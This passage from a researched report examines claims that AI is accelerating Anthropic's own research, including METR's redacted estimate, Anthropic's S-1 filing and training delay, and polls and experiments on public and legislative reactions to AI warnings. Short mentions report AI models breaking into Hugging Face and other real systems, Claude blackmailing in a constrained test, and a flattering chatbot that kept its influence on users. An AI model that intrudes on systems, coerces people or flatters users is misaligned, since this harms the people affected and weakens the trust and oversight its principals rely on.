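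Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. Its policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### How METR reached its estimate

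METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and the end of October, working roughly the combined hours of two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment except free use of Claude for the work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, internal training metrics, headcount and computing power. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models.

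The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access instead of a release date. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

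Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper.

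Most of the team settled on "about twice", though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

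All of this applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. The finding may not extend to deciding which experiment is worth running. AP (2026) did not mention this limit in its opening sentence, where it said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### What can a reader conclude from a redacted assessment?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions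 matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

The stated reason is believable. A description of which research tasks AI speeds up most would help competitors speed up their own research, and if faster AI research is dangerous, so is helping competitors do it. The description would also help them commercially, so Anthropic had an interest in withholding it whether or not safety was the motive.

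The redactions are less damaging because METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on hidden evidence. They may have left the published evidence lopsided, but they can't have biased METR's own judgement, because METR had read the redacted material. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, which gave it some influence over what METR saw.

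If the reader trusts METR, "about twice" is therefore best read as an informed judgement with a wide margin of error. Otherwise, the reader has only the benchmark estimate of between 1.1 and 2.9, which barely excludes no acceleration. METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even Cotra, who thought the threshold had already been crossed, noted that the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz proposed that Congress subpoena the full report.

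### Why the filing was different

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the filing an American company must make before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares over an important false statement or omission in it, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An investor suing over a misleading blog post would usually have to show intent or recklessness. Listed American companies have some statutory protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but it does not cover a first share offering. No regulator vouches for the filing's contents, as its cover page states.

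These rules probably explain the change of November 2. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened. Anthropic first wrote that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, then added that this had happened before. The company would not have faced the same pressure to make that correction in a blog post.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a member of the public who followed the company's blog would have missed it. Investors could read the same sentence as good news.

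### Did the warnings raise Anthropic's value?

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which suggested that the world should be able to slow AI development down. 龙 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that some critics said the warning was marketing by a company worth nearly a trillion dollars that had already filed confidentially to sell shares.

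Faster research was part of what Anthropic offered investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic argued that it would lose to rivals without it. He also thought the filing considerably played down the danger. A company selling shares would want to say a lot about its technology's power and little about catastrophe. Anthropic also needed investors to expect enormous growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, against third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

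The August report fits poorly with the marketing theory. If Anthropic had wanted to impress investors with its acceleration, it would obviously have published "plausibly more than double" ten weeks before the filing, but it published a weaker claim. The theory could still be right, because securities law restricts promotion before a share sale and cautious lawyers may have preferred the duller wording, though they did not stop the company from publishing its June essay.

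The warnings' effect on Anthropic's valuation can't be measured directly. The usual method is to check how the share price moved on the day of each warning, but the shares had no public market. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company was still revising its filing on November 17. Revenue was also growing so fast (from an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 to an expected $50 billion by the end of June) that it could explain a very high valuation on its own. The evidence supports a narrower charge, that Anthropic warned the public about the same development it presented to investors as a plan.

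### Google's two answers

Google DeepMind gave nearly the opposite account of its own research. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed an unusually good model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

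In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He used the term loosely to mean that AI helps build its successors, a much weaker claim than that AI builds them alone.

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to hold a steady pace, so a flat trend doesn't show that AI is contributing nothing. Still, Google had explained its best recent result in October without giving AI the credit. Either something changed within weeks or AI got more credit in the interview than in the report. The report is better evidence because it gave figures.

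### Fears inside the companies, and a delay

On November 24, Axios reported on employees' fears about unreleased AI models. Employees' views deserve attention because METR's work confirmed that Anthropic had unreleased models and that these strengthened the case for acceleration. But their fears don't measure acceleration, and the emoji polls show that staff judge even their own productivity only loosely.

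In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

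The delay could be a costly signal, evidence that Anthropic believes its own warning. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, so the delay went further than the company had led investors to expect. A company trying to raise its share price would also probably not delay a product just before selling shares.

The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, however. Smaller-scale research continued, and the computers reserved for training could do other work. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure measures the benefit to the public, not the cost to Anthropic, which could still lose six weeks of sales from a better model. The release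 pause probably costs Anthropic more while it lasts, because it keeps finished models from paying customers, but Anthropic can end it when it decides its filters are good enough.

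## Surveys and experiments on how the public and legislators respond

Within days of the spying report, Senator Chris Murphy had publicly expressed alarm and Yann LeCun had publicly scorned that alarm, but the reactions of a few outspoken people are weak evidence of how legislators or the public respond in general. Experiments are better evidence because researchers randomly assign who reads which text, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text. No published experiment seems to have tested the most relevant text, a company's announcement that its own model is dangerous. The closest studies used emails, headlines and articles about AI in general.

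### Legislators

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. In their own account, carried by the Living Library, the researchers give the example of a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also presented AI either as an ethical issue or as a matter of technological competition. The researchers then counted clicks on further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

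Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and competitive versions also did equally well. These percentages are relative to the comparison group, so the absolute change may be small. If 5% of offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%.

A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious, but not that a legislator believed the email or changed a vote. The sender also had no product to sell, unlike an AI company. The result is still relevant to Anthropic's wish for "visceral" findings to describe to policymakers, because a dry summary might have drawn about as much of their attention as a story about blackmail.

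Some evidence from outside AI suggests that information can change legislators' positions too. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for each bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not. The centre's summary is that policymakers follow informed expertise. But Zelizer was working for a caucus of their colleagues, so the legislators probably trusted him more than they would trust a company's lobbyist.

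Newer research on officials and AI covers different questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, which predate every announcement discussed here except GPT-2's. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff used a survey and a case study to examine partisan conflict over AI in state legislatures. None of these studies tests whether officials believe a company's claim about what its model can do. The only evidence on that comes from the hearings and letters, in which members of Congress mostly repeated the stronger version of what Anthropic had told them.

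### Do warnings of catastrophe change minds?

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as repeating human biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

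The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the distraction argument for individual readers. It is weaker evidence for legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time or space and may have to drop one subject to cover another. The experiments also measured worry soon after people read a few headlines, not what they thought or did months later.

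The wording of a warning may matter less than its content. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* surveyed 815 Americans about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Four groups read fairly neutral material about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the software in human terms, and half got one that avoided such terms. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophe.

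Describing the technology in human terms made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But the catastrophe articles left people with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The responses about society had a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which means they were that many times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift.

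The result on safety testing is less certain. Its Bayes factor was only about 37. The researchers also asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles, always in the same order, so the questions may have caused some of the change. The evidence was also inconclusive on whether the articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI, which is surprising because the articles compared AI to nuclear weapons.

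This partly answers the complaint about the loaded language in Anthropic's blackmail study, since the researchers used passages from that study in their materials. People seem to respond more to what a model reportedly did than to the verbs used to describe it, at least after one reading. The researchers point out that years of exposure to such language could still have an effect.

Views can shift much more among people who have chosen to attend a talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Among 89 attendees, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The survey had no comparison group, and people who go to a talk on whether AI could end humanity are not typical of the public. They also answered immediately after hearing the arguments.

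Campaigners who want the public to act have concluded that their messages should not lead with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

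The consultancy Engagious gave similar advice after running focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then telling the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and only then discussing future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion. But the real incident quickly became campaign material, since Engagious was running these sessions within a month of OpenAI's admission.

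### Whom do people believe about AI?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether the source of a dangerous capability claim affects how readily people believe it, so the available evidence is indirect. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could take one sentence, such as Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, attribute it at random to Anthropic, a government institute or a university, and ask readers how likely it was to be true.

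Most Americans distrust AI companies. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust the companies may still believe their warnings, because someone who thinks these leaders are reckless could easily believe that they have built something dangerous.

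Whom people trust to judge a model's safety depends on the options they are given. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, while the government's order kept Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. When respondents were asked to pick one, twice as many trusted the government as trusted Anthropic to judge whether the model was safe. The question did not include an independent expert as an option.

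For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the progressive polling group Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies that they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency by a third, and AI companies by 21%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites research from several other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

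Telling people about a source's flaws may not stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot prone to flattery. Some saw a banner disclosing the flattery, and others saw one that also described its effect on users. The banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did little to reduce its influence on people. With an effect of 0.16, a random person who saw a banner would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

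Advice from a chatbot is very different from a company's announcement. But if the same pattern holds, telling readers that a company profits from its warnings might lower their opinion of the company without making them much more sceptical of the warnings.

### Opinion before and after April 2026

The Mythos announcement on April 7 alarmed bankers and officials, so it might have shifted public opinion too. Along with Navigator's survey, two earlier ones are useful for comparison: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which compares 2026 with 2025.

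| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
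| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October 2026 |

The largest shift in the Quinnipiac series came before Anthropic announced Mythos. Quinnipiac finished its spring interviews on March 23, two weeks before the announcement, and by then the share expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen 11 points in a year. Six months later it was two points lower, a change well within the margin of error. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI had also risen before April, from 69% to 74%.

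In Navigator's polls, the share of respondents naming AI as a top-five issue rose by only four points between December and August, a period that includes the Mythos announcement. It then rose by ten points in about two months. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, and more cases emerged in September. Midterm elections were also approaching, and the polls can't separate these causes.

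Public views of AI improved even as it received more attention. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. A single month's change may be partly noise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new warning turns people further against AI.

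Differences in wording can look like differences in opinion. Gallup's 39% is probably so far below Quinnipiac's figures because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in late September. Without an earlier result for the same question, that figure can't show whether any announcement changed opinion.

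Polls also offer some evidence on whether warnings work as advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued in March that portraying AI as immensely powerful helps companies raise money but frightens consumers. It cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th. This was Anthropic's first year in the ranking, so it is unclear whether Mythos helped. Its dispute with the Pentagon may have mattered more.

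People want regulation even when they have a low opinion of the companies calling for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate each feature's effect on the choice. Policies that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, equivalent to winning about 56% of choices against 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

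Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. A company might therefore increase demand for regulation by convincing people of a danger, even if they distrust the company. But the finding is a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured people's views of the risk and did not try to change them. The resulting demand also might not suit the company, because American respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation.

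### How news media cover AI risks

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) is a content analysis of a large number of news articles. It compares the share of articles in each country that covered each type of AI risk. Coverage differed significantly between countries for every type except privacy and security. The paper also compares American outlets by political leaning, which *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) had identified as a gap in earlier research.

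Counts like these show which dangers the press covers, but not whether articles about system cards kept the company's qualifications. Nobody seems to have studied this question systematically. The known examples, such as the reports that left out how Anthropic had narrowed Claude's options in the blackmail test, are a small selection. A proper study would collect every news story about a set of system cards and have several people independently record whether each mentioned the test conditions, the uncertainty and the safeguards.

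### Lessons from health and disaster warnings

Research on other dangers fills some of these gaps, though it may not carry over to AI. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly from studies of health messages. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and when they called for a single action rather than a lasting change of habit.

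A software warning can meet those conditions because an administrator can install a patch. When a company announces that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, an ordinary reader can do almost nothing except worry or write to a legislator.

How persuasive a speaker is also depends on whether the argument serves the speaker's interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read arguments attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker law enforcement but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, against his own interest. A company that warns about its own product may also seem to be arguing against its interest, but a reader who thinks fear helps sell AI will see the warning as self-serving. This could explain why the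 same announcement impresses some audiences and irritates others.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 people in China, in which the warnings came from the government, an AI system or both. People trusted the government's warnings more than the AI system's, and trusted warnings most when the two sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people treat warnings from AI companies the same way, they could follow a company's warning even when officials say the risk is low.

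The evidence on repeated false alarms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with a higher false alarm rate. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and that residents had little idea what the rate was.

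People would find it even harder to keep count of false alarms about AI than of false tornado warnings, because everyone soon knows whether a tornado came. A warning that a model might help a novice build a weapon can be correct even if nobody ever tries, and if it is wrong, nobody may find out. Support for regulation rose during a year of repeated warnings, which suggests that the public had not tired of them. But that year also included real break-ins, so the rise doesn't show how people would respond to warnings that no event ever confirmed.

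Forecasters may be able to limit the damage from false alarms by stating how likely the event is. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people use overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice, while a modest reduction in false alarms did neither. AI companies seldom publish a probability when they cannot rule out a danger.
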